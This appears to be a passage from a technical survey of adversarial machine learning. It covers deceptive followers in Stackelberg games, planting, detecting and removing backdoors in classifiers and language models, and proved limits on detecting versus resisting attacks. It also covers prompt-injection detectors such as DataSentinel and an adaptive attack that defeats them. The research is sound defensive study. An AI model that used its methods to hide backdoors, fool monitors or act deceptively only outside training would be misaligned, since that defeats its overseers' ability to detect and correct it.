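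Now suppose that a type A poacher always acts like type B. The agency divides its time equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 and earns 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 instead of 0. The agency's average payoff drops from 0.25 to 0. It can't detect the deception from behavior because the two types behave identically.

Gan and colleagues' countermeasure makes imitation unprofitable. The agency commits to a menu of patrols, one for each type it might observe. The patrol for type A stays the same. For type B, the agency patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a type B poacher prefers area 2. A type A poacher imitating type B would also have to attack area 2, and would earn about −1/3. The type A poacher therefore behaves as type A, and the agency averages 0.2475, almost as much as it would against honest poachers.

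The menu works only if a poacher who imitates another type has to keep behaving like that type. A type A poacher who imitated type B during the learning period and then attacked area 1 would still earn about 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case for future work.

Finding even a rough approximation to the best menu is NP-hard when there are many types. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can also randomize among the entries for each type and chooses a menu under which no type gains by imitating another. In Gan and colleagues' simulations of random games, leaders who ignored deception usually lost little, though the loss grew with the number of types. In one specially constructed game, however, such a leader loses almost everything.

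Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, study a follower that can feign any payoffs instead of choosing from a fixed list of types. They prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can compute the necessary false payoffs in polynomial time.

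In one of their examples, the follower can join in or stay out. The leader earns 1 if it plays its first action and the follower joins, and 0 otherwise. The follower earns α if it stays out. If it joins, it earns 1 when the leader plays its second action and 0 when the leader plays its first. The leader plays its first action as often as it can without making the follower stay out, which is a fraction 1 − α of the time. Suppose the true α is 0.2.

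| Value of α that the follower acts on | Leader plays its first action | Leader's payoff | Follower's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A suspicious leader could check whether the follower's responses are consistent with some set of payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues prove that this check doesn't help against a careful follower, who can bring about all the same outcomes with responses that pass it.

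Their theorem also implies that feigned preferences pose little threat to the defender in some games. In the two-input example, committing first earns the defender no more than it can guarantee anyway, so no pretense can lower its payoff. In the slow-check example, the defender can guarantee −1 by checking everything, compared with about −0.7 if it knows the spammers' payoffs. But spammers gain nothing by pretending, because any outcome in which some reworded spam gets through would give the defender less than −1.

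In other games, the defender needs evidence about payoffs from sources the attacker doesn't control, such as black-market prices. Birmpas and colleagues expect the best menu to be very hard to compute when the follower can feign any payoffs, and they leave open how much it would help to limit how far false payoffs can differ from true ones. Leaders can deceive too. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a leader who rewards one of a learning follower's actions until the follower rates it highly, then switches to a strategy that makes that action a poor choice.

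### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a chosen input, the trigger, sets off. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a four-step game to study when a defender can recognize the trigger as it arrives.

1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier from a given class.
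2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored classifier from the same class. It has to differ from the original on the trigger, and may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

The defender can inspect the classifier it receives and run it on further random inputs, but has no second classifier to compare it with.

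Detection is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with an original classifier that already treated that input strangely, then produce the backdoored version by removing the oddity, and the defender could not tell which classifier came first.

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with n features, it is n + 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can be right with a probability of at most

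max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Detection therefore works if the backdoor changes a much smaller share of inputs than 1 / (VC dimension).

Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes the classifier's label for one input in 10,000. The defender runs the suspect classifier on about 2,000 random inputs, trains a fresh classifier on the answers, and checks how it labels the input in question. At most a fifth of these samples contain an input whose label was changed, so most fresh classifiers learn the original behavior. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the fresh classifiers disagree with the suspect one about the input in question. By the bound in the proof, the defender is right about 98.5% of the time.

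This approach fails if the backdoor can change a share of inputs as large as 1 / (VC dimension). The attacker can then choose a distribution in which every input's label is independent of the others, so the rest of the classifier's behavior gives no information about the trigger.

In general, this detector takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it to train the fresh classifiers, and detection also takes polynomial time. But some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the tests the tree applies to an input before reaching an answer. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs lead to an endpoint 20 or more tests deep. If a backdoor changes the output on fewer than one input in a trillion, its trigger must lead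 to an endpoint at least that deep, unless it already did in the original tree.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing on Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which include most practical programs of fixed input length. The proof relies on two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that a program can scramble two circuits with the same behavior so that nobody can efficiently tell the results apart. The obstacle is computational, since a defender with unlimited time would win this game almost every time.

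Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. They note that the analogy is imperfect because nothing in ordinary training forces the trigger to be random. Retraining is also a less convincing defense against deceptive alignment, because a similar training process would have produced the deceptive behavior.

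### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The defender in that game has the trigger, but before deployment a buyer usually has only the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application very slightly. The researchers prove that some backdoors of this kind are undetectable by any polynomial-time test, under the following assumptions.

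| Model | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs for inputs of the tester's choice | Nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures |
| Classifiers that use random Fourier features, a standard way of transforming inputs | The whole model and its training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard in the worst case |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random units | The whole model and its training data | Finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network is hard on average |

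With the signature-based backdoor, a tester can't efficiently find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen many triggers can't produce a new one. This backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network.

In the other two cases, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses, so checking the training data doesn't reveal the backdoor. These results cover two simple training methods and don't show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in every deep network.

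Undetectable backdoors also limit what robustness tests can establish. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, and an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for that method. The attacker could then supply a classifier that a small change to any input would fool, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. A bank could instead demand proof that the company training its classifier did so correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

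### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power than one who supplies the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the model receives information about that rule only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule from those examples during training. A defender with full access to the model and the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

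Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the products, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The table shows how often each side classified new sequences correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

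| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models fit most of the training examples for the hard rule by memorizing them, and learned nothing that carried over to new sequences.

This result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists, and the defender still has to obtain examples of triggers. Kaneko tried generating them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. For backdoors that required several phrases to appear together, this worked with up to eight phrases, though more complex rules required more examples. With ten phrases it mostly failed. The theorem excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule. It doesn't contradict the 2022 results, because those backdoors enter through the model's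 parameters or the random numbers used in training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compared removing backdoors that nobody can detect to washing hands without checking them for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some learning problems, backdoors can be removed without being detected.

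Their idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Without learning which inputs the program gets wrong, the user can repeat this 101 times with different random values of u and take the most common result, which is right at least 99% of the time even if the program's direct answer for x + y is wrong.

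The same approach works on a classifier or other model if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of result.

- If the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a category that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few variables, the defender can produce an entire clean model.
- If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, the defender can compute a clean answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation.

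In both cases the defender only has to query the model, without seeing its parameters. The clean answers are accurate on average, though not guaranteed to be correct for every input, and they are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

Randomized smoothing gives less protection because it queries the model only near the input in question. An attacker who built the model can corrupt that whole neighborhood without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues' method queries the model across the whole input distribution, where a model with good average accuracy has to be right most of the time. The 2022 paper found that adding noise to inputs can neutralize a backdoor, but only if the defender knows a limit on how much the trigger changes an input.

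Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution of inputs but not the trigger. In the cleaning problem, nature sets the distribution and the correct labels, while the attacker may choose the input. This setup suits a tax office worried about one particular fraudulent return, if it has good reason to believe the correct answers follow a simple enough formula. Cleaning also has to take less work than training a new model, since a defender who could easily train one wouldn't need the untrusted model.

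## Proved limits: detecting an attack versus resisting it

The cleaning method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues gives correct answers without establishing whether a model has a backdoor. Many designers of detectors have hoped to do the reverse and notice an altered input without working out what the original showed. Tramèr proved that a defender who only detects altered inputs can handle changes at most twice as large as one who must classify them correctly, provided that the attacker can move an input only a limited distance and computing time doesn't matter.

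### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem starts from a robust detector, as defined earlier, which labels an unaltered input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels any altered version within distance ε. Tramèr converts any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input.

1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.
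3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

This classifier is at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs. It is robust to changes of up to ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust to changes of up to ε.

The proof of the second claim starts with an input x on which the detector is robust and an altered version x′ within ε/2 of x. The classifier could fail in three ways.

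- The detector gives x′ a wrong label. But x′ is within ε of x, so a robust detector can't do this.
- The search finds an accepted input with a wrong label. That input is within ε/2 of x′, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, so the input is within ε of x. Again, a robust detector can't mislabel it.
- The search finds nothing, and the random label is wrong. But x itself is within ε/2 of x′, and a robust detector accepts x, so the search always finds something.

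Suppose inputs are points on a line. Unaltered inputs lie at 0 (class A) or 10 (class B), and the detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either point. It is robust to changes of up to 8, because an attacker who starts at 0 can get no further than 8, and the detector accepts nothing below 9 as class B. The classifier therefore searches within half that distance, 4.

| Received input | Detector | Accepted inputs within 4 | Classifier |
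|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | (no search needed) | A |
| 3.5 | Rejects | −0.5 to 1, all A | A |
| 5 | Rejects | 1 (A) and 9 (B) | A or B |
| 6.5 | Rejects | 9 to 10.5, all B | B |

The guarantee holds despite the tie at 5, because an attacker who can move an input by at most 4 can't reach 5 from either side.

The example also shows that the option to reject inputs is somewhat useful. A detector that accepted only the exact points 0 and 10 would withstand any change smaller than 10, whereas no classifier without this option can withstand a change of 5, because an input at 5 could have come from either point.

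The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct transmission errors. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, using the codewords 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because one or two errors can't turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct one error by choosing the nearer codeword, for example by reading 010 as 000. In Tramèr's classifier, unaltered inputs correspond to codewords and the attacker's changes correspond to transmission errors.

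### Turning a classifier into a detector

The conversion also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust to changes of up to ε/2 into a detector robust to changes of up to ε. The defender runs the classifier on the received input, then searches within ε/2 of that input for any other input that the classifier labels differently. If the search finds one, the defender rejects the received input. Otherwise, the defender uses the classifier's label.

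Suppose a classifier on the number line answers A below 5 and B from 5 upward, and withstands changes of 4. The new detector rejects everything from 1 up to 9, because those points are within 4 of the boundary. An attacker who starts at 0 and moves up by 8 lands at 8, which the detector rejects.

This direction reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. If some honest class A inputs lie at 3, the classifier labels them correctly, but the detector rejects them because they could be altered class B inputs. In general, the detector is right on unaltered inputs only as often as the classifier is right under attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, the best classifier at the time labeled about 79% of photographs correctly when the attacker could change each color value by up to 4 out of 255. The detector made from it would correctly label only about 79% of unaltered photographs.

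Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof uses a point halfway between the original and the altered input. Such a point exists for brightness values, but not always for text. If distance is the number of changed words and ε is 1, the search covers only changes of up to half a word, so it finds nothing and the detector never rejects.

### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. A detector can fail on an input because of a false alarm, a miss or an ordinary classification error, so its robust accuracy is at least

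1 − (false alarm rate) − (miss rate) − (ordinary error rate).

The reported rates for one CIFAR-10 detector were 20%, 19% and 5% against changes of up to 4.0, measured as straight-line distance between images. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, so a slow classifier must exist with at least that accuracy against changes of up to 2.0. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

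Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier better than the state of the art at the time, usually by a wide margin. The table shows six of these comparisons. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Images | Largest change, ε | Robust accuracy reported for the detector at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
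|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.9 (straight-line distance) | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (straight-line distance) | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (straight-line distance) | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per color value | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10 levels per color value | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26 levels per color value | at least 7% | 5% |

The MNIST result is the least believable. A change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make a change that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could flag.

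Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or the reported figures were too high. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the figures were too high, because most of the tests used fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

The implied classifier is allowed an enormous search, but Tramèr argues that its accuracy would still be surprising because researchers don't know how to turn extra computing into robustness. Robustness seems to be limited by a shortage of data. Minimax training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. The implied classifier needs no more training examples than the detector, and does all its extra computing after training. A breakthrough is therefore unlikely but still possible, since other researchers have constructed artificial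 tasks in which computing is the obstacle.

Certified methods give a mathematical guarantee for each input, which avoids the problem of weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4 levels, which implies a slow detector with 39% against changes of up to 8. An efficient certified detector had reached 37% at that distance. At twice these distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. The factor of two matched what researchers had achieved, although Tramèr considers this comparison less informative because extra computing helps with certification.

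### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier built from a detector is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and if each can move by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A faster search might miss the images that the detector accepts, and for neural networks no efficient method is guaranteed to find them. A task could therefore have an efficient detector but no efficient robust classifier.

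The same gap determines which other limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier can withstand changes of a certain size, however long it computes, then no detector can withstand changes twice as large. (The paper says "half as large", but the theorem supports only "twice as large". In the example on the line, no classifier withstands a change of 5, but the detector withstands 8.) Some researchers have proved that learning a robust classifier would take too much computing time for certain tasks. Those proofs don't limit detectors, because the theorem yields only a slow classifier from a detector, and the proofs don't rule out slow classifiers.

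The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. A limit of one small patch of adjacent pixels, such as a sticker on a road sign, breaks this rule. Two patches in opposite corners are each within the limit, but together they don't form one small patch.

### A protocol without a distance limit

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) drops the distance limit and lets the attacker submit any input. It instead limits both sides' computing time and the number of labeled examples each can collect. The game has three rounds.

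1. The defender trains a model and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
2. The attacker studies the model and sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds. In defense by detection, it only decides whether to flag the batch. In defense by mitigation, it also supplies new answers, which can differ from the model's.

A successful defense has to meet three conditions, each with high probability.

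- Correctness: the model has a low error rate on ordinary inputs.
- Completeness: the defender doesn't flag a batch of ordinary inputs. This limits false alarms.
- Soundness: whatever efficient method the attacker uses, the defender flags the batch or the answers are nearly all right. In defense by detection these are the original model's answers, and in defense by mitigation they are the new ones.

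For classification, where each input has one right answer, a task that allows detection also allows mitigation, and vice versa. Going from detection to mitigation is easy, because the defender can return the model's answers along with the detector's decision. If the model makes many mistakes, the detector flags the batch.

A defender can turn mitigation into detection by comparing the new answers with the model's and flagging the batch if they differ too often. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 inputs and the permitted error rate is 1%. On an ordinary batch, random variation might raise the number of errors to 20 for the model and 20 for the new answers, so the two sets would differ on at most 40 inputs. The defender therefore flags any batch with more than 40 differences, as well as any that the mitigation method flags. If an attacker gets the model to make more than 70 errors, the batch can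 escape the flag only if the new answers differ from the model's on at most 40 inputs. The new answers would then contain more than 30 errors, which soundness makes unlikely.

Unlike Tramèr's conversion, this one is efficient in computing time and data. But its guarantee is weaker, because a mitigating defender may still flag a batch instead of answering, while Tramèr's classifier has to answer every time. The equivalence therefore doesn't provide an efficient way to turn a detector into a classifier that never refuses. It also assumes an honest trainer, which excludes the undetectable backdoors covered earlier.

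### A task that allows mitigation but not detection

Comparing answers doesn't work as a test for attacks when an input has many right answers. Two good translators will word most sentences differently, so a difference between their translations isn't evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser use this fact to construct a generative task in which a defender can answer hostile inputs correctly but can't recognize them.

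In this task, a question at difficulty level k contains a proof that someone holds k different digital signatures of a fixed message. A valid answer is a proof of holding at least k + ⌊√k⌋ signatures. Nobody can forge signatures, so the main way to get more is to collect more examples. Each level is half as common as the one below, so a model can answer almost every ordinary question after seeing few examples.

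Suppose training gives the defender 10,000 signatures, so the model's highest proof is at level 10,000. The attacker starts with a question at level 1, submits the model's answer as the next question, and repeats this. After at most a couple of hundred steps, the attacker has the level 10,000 proof. When the attacker submits that proof as a question, the model would need to give an answer at level 10,100, which it can't do.

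The attacker then encrypts this question. Half of all ordinary inputs in the task are also encrypted, and encryption hides the level, so no efficient detector can tell the hard question from an easy one. Flagging every encrypted input would also flag half of the honest ones. The attacker sends an ordinary unencrypted question half of the time, so the proportion of encrypted inputs stays normal.

A mitigating defender never flags anything, and it doesn't need to know how hard the question is. It has kept its 10,000 signatures private, and it collects about 200 more from fresh examples after the attacker has committed to a question. It can then produce the higher proof and compute an encrypted answer without decrypting the question. In general, if training takes K examples, the number of extra examples needed for mitigation is proportional to √K.

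The defender's advantage depends more on secrecy than on timing. The defender could collect the extra examples during training, as long as it didn't use them to train the model it sends to the attacker. If it published the stronger model, the attacker could use that model to create a harder question.

The proof relies on three cryptographic tools, all of which the researchers assume to be secure.

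| Tool | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption | Lets anyone compute on encrypted data, with separate keys for separate identities |
| Publicly verifiable zero-knowledge succinct arguments (zk-SNARKs) | Prove in a short message that someone holds k signatures, without revealing them |
| Strongly unforgeable signatures | Prevent someone with many signatures from making another |

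The attacker uses a separate key because the defender might have hidden a stronger model that works only on encrypted questions, and the level 10,000 question would not fool that model. With its own key, the attacker can test the model on encrypted questions and decrypt the answers before choosing which question to send.

The two halves of the theorem also make different assumptions about how much data the attacker has. Detection fails even if the attacker has only a constant number of examples and the detector has any polynomial number. Mitigation works only if the attacker collects no more than a fixed fraction of the number of examples used in training. An attacker with as many signatures as the defender could write harder questions without the model's help.

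Gluch and Goldwasser compare their setting to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. They also see a parallel with developers' growing use of computation while a model answers. That parallel is loose, because the defender in the proof succeeds by using fresh data and keeping it secret, not by computing for longer on the same data. The task in the proof is also artificial, so the theorem shows that detection can be harder than mitigation but doesn't establish that this is true for jailbreaks.

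### Watermarks, transferable attacks and defenses

The attack in that task fools any model trained on K examples, but not one trained on slightly more. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) examines when a classification task allows a defense and what happens when it doesn't. It proves that every learnable task has at least one of three things.

- A defense is a model with a detector, under essentially the conditions for defense by detection.
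- A watermark is a set of secret inputs that a model's owner can use to recognize copies. The inputs look ordinary. Someone who trained a model independently can answer them correctly, but someone who took the owner's model and has much less computing power can't.
- A transferable attack is a way to produce inputs that look ordinary and fool every defender with a given amount of computing power, whatever model that defender trains.

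The proof sets up a zero-sum game between a player who writes inputs and a player who must answer or flag them. Strategies are programs up to a certain size. There are exponentially many of them, but the number is finite, so the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the answering player does well enough at equilibrium, its strategy yields a defense. The defender trains a model, runs the equilibrium strategy alongside it, and flags a batch if the strategy flags it or if the model's answers differ too often from the strategy's. If the answering player does badly, the other player's strategy yields inputs that fool small programs and are hard to distinguish from ordinary inputs. These inputs are a watermark if some larger program can answer them, and a transferable attack otherwise.

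The defender may need roughly the square of the attacker's computing power. An equilibrium strategy can mix an enormous number of programs, but choosing at random from a much shorter list works almost as well. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the list needs about as many programs as the opponent's programs have elementary steps. If each program has about 1,000 steps, the whole list takes about a million steps. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest treating the failure of a defender with the square of the attacker's budget to build a defense as evidence that a transferable attack exists. The formal theorem is somewhat weaker than this summary because its guarantee applies only to some input sizes, not to every sufficiently large one.

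They also construct a transferable attack. Inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the center separates the two classes. As in the signature task, half the inputs are encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, then encrypts a random point close to it.

Suppose the attacker's estimate has an error rate of 1%, and a defender with much more data has an error rate of 0.1%. The defender's errors all lie close to the line, and the attacker picks points from a region there that is about ten times as wide as the region of errors. The defender therefore gets about 10% of the encrypted points wrong. The attacker sends an encrypted point half the time, so the defender's overall error rate is about 5%, or 50 times its rate on ordinary inputs. A better-trained defender can still lose because the attacker only has to find the difficult region, not classify the points in it.

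This example doesn't quite fit the theorem about classification, because each input has more than one right answer. The correct answer to an encrypted point is an encrypted label, and the same label has many encryptions. The example shows that transferable attacks exist, but not that they exist for any ordinary classification task.

The three possibilities can also overlap. Głuch and colleagues construct tasks that have both a defense and a watermark, with different limits on the two sides' computing power.

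### Limits from information and limits from computation

Some of these limits exist because the defender lacks information, and others because using the information would take too long. Faster computers could help only with the second kind.

| Obstacle | Source of the limit | Would unlimited computing time remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling a point at 5 on the line | Information | No |
| Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier | Computation | Yes, by searching every nearby input |
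| Noticing a hard question among encrypted ones | Computation | Yes, by breaking the encryption |
| Labeling an encrypted point near the line through the circle | Both | No, but the defender could see that the point is suspicious |

In the circle example, a defender that broke the encryption would see that the point lay close to its estimated boundary and could flag it. The defender would still need more examples to label the point reliably, because its data doesn't contain the boundary's exact position. The limit in the earlier coin example is purely informational, so neither faster computers nor more flips would help.

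Głuch and colleagues show that when the class of possible correct labelings has a bounded VC dimension, an efficient defense exists even against attackers with unlimited computing time. The size of this defense grows polynomially with the VC dimension and the inverse of the error rate. No transferable attack is possible in this case, because the defender can get enough information from a moderate number of examples.

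Transferable attacks require a computationally hard problem. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with such an attack contains two distributions that are easy to sample from and statistically far apart, but that no program within the defender's size limit can tell apart. Cryptographers build encryption from pairs like these, and the encrypted inputs in the constructed tasks provide one. A transferable attack on photographs or email would also require such a pair in that data, and the theorems don't show whether one exists there.

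## Detectors for images and language models tested against adaptive attackers

Researchers have to measure how well detectors work on real photographs, emails and web pages, because the theorems about detection don't show this. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker in the test can respond to the detector. Some researchers also include such an attacker in training.

### Turning a game into a training method

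*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to train a detector of prompt injection. It builds on an older method called known-answer detection. Before an application processes an outside document, a separate detection model receives the document along with an instruction to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and ignore everything else. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it probably followed instructions in the document instead, so the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, the detector lets the document through.

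This method only works if injected instructions can distract the detection model. When Liu and colleagues tried it with two models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, it missed 95% and 99% of the documents that an adaptive attacker had altered. DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be more susceptible than usual to injected instructions, and leaves unchanged the separate backend model that does the application's work.

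Let L be the detection model's loss on a document, which is −ln of the probability that it repeats the key. The attacker wants this loss to be low on an altered document, and also wants the backend model to carry out the injected task. If M measures how far the backend's answer is from the one the attacker wants, then

attacker's payoff = −L(altered document) − α × M(altered document).

The defender adjusts the detection model to minimize

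defender's cost = −(average L on altered documents) + β × (average L on clean documents).

The first term penalizes misses and the second penalizes false alarms. Liu and colleagues set both α and β to 1.

Suppose the detection model repeats the key 99% of the time after clean text and 5% of the time after altered text. The losses are 0.01 and 3.00, so the objective, which the defender minimizes, is 0.01 − 3.00 = −2.99. If the attacker then revises the altered text so that the model repeats the key 60% of the time, the loss on altered text falls to 0.51 and the objective rises to −0.50. More training can lower that rate again.

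M doesn't depend on the detection model, and the penalty for false alarms doesn't depend on the attacker's text. As in the classification game, neither term affects the other side's best response, so both sides' goals can be combined into a single minimax problem in which the defender moves first.

In each round of training, an inner step makes 10 updates to the altered text to get it past the current detection model, and an outer step then makes 500 updates to the detection model. The simulated attacker knows the secret key, which a real attacker wouldn't. To save computing, the inner step varies only one short passage, which it uses in every altered document. Three rounds took about three hours and cost about $0.90 in rented computing.

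### Results on seven tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on seven tasks, including spam detection and summarization, with six language models and nine existing attacks. It missed at most 7% of altered texts for any combination of task and attack, and flagged one of 700 clean texts.

That sample is too small to measure such a low false alarm rate precisely, and small differences in the rate matter when attacks are rare. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection and the detector catches every one, about 41% of alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 700 (0.14%). The data don't rule out a rate of 0.7%, at which only about 13% of alarms would be real.

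They also tried three adaptive attacks, each with sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) as the injected task. The detector caught every instance of two of them. The table shows what share of the third, an optimized attack, each version of the detector missed.

| Detection model | Application has a different task | Application has the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18–53% | 93% |
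| Trained without the inner attack step | 16–43% | 96% |
| Trained with the inner attack step | 0–6% | 87% |

Most of the improvement came from including the attacker in training, but the secret key also helped. When Liu and colleagues applied the same alternating training to a model that simply classified documents as clean or altered, the model flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts and missed 13% to 57% of texts altered by an existing attack.

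The last column shows a weakness they acknowledge. If an application judges whether reviews are positive and the attacker only wants a different verdict, the altered review needs only misleading content, not an instruction. The detection model then has no instruction to follow, so it repeats the key. Catching the attack then requires detecting an ordinary adversarial example, which Tramèr proved is nearly as hard as classifying one correctly. The detector can also raise false alarms when data contain harmless instructions, such as when a chatbot user pastes in a document along with a request.

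### The case that the flaw is structural

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that training can't repair known-answer detection. The detection model reads the key and the untrusted text in the same prompt, so nothing isolates the test from the text it is testing. A miss can happen in two ways, which gives

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε₁ is the probability that the model ignores the injected instructions and repeats the key, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows them and the key appears in its answer anyway. Making the model more susceptible reduces ε₁, but it also gives the attacker more control over the answer, which can increase ε₂.

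Choudhary and colleagues tested the published DataSentinel model with an adaptive attack. The model caught only 1% to 13% of altered texts for six of the seven injected tasks, and 54% for summarization, the task used in its training. It did much worse on these attacks than the same model without the special training. Liu and colleagues, who developed DataSentinel, had tried a similar attack, and the detector caught every instance. Its success in three earlier adaptive tests was therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a new adaptive attack.

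Minimax training protects only against attacks that the inner step can find, and in DataSentinel the inner step could vary only one passage. Choudhary and colleagues doubt that a wider search would help enough, because the same instruction can be worded in countless ways and the model would have to learn to follow some injected instructions while resisting others.

### Whether alternating training reaches an equilibrium

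Liu and colleagues claim only an approximate solution to their minimax problem. Their error rates leveled off after about three rounds, which shows that further training stopped helping against the test attacks, but either player might still have been able to do better. Balcan and colleagues proved that alternating best responses can cycle forever even with a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a language model. With language models, the losses aren't convex and the inner step finds only an approximately best attack, so there is even less reason to expect convergence.

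Researchers can test a trained attacker and defender by freezing each in turn and continuing to train the other. If neither can improve, the pair is close to an equilibrium among the strategies that training can find. Keeping old opponents in the training mix also makes a defender less likely to lose its resistance to earlier attacks. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen similarly kept every earlier disguise when retraining their spam filter.

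### Training attacker and defender models together

In several methods from 2026, the attacker and the defender are both language models that learn by trial and error. The defender is usually the model that performs the task, so these methods train it to resist attacks instead of adding a separate detector.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use an attacker model to rewrite harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. The defender should comply with the harmless requests and answer the harmful ones with safe information on a related subject. The attacker is rewarded when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The game is not zero-sum because the attacker would then be rewarded as much for making the defender produce gibberish as for getting harmful help.

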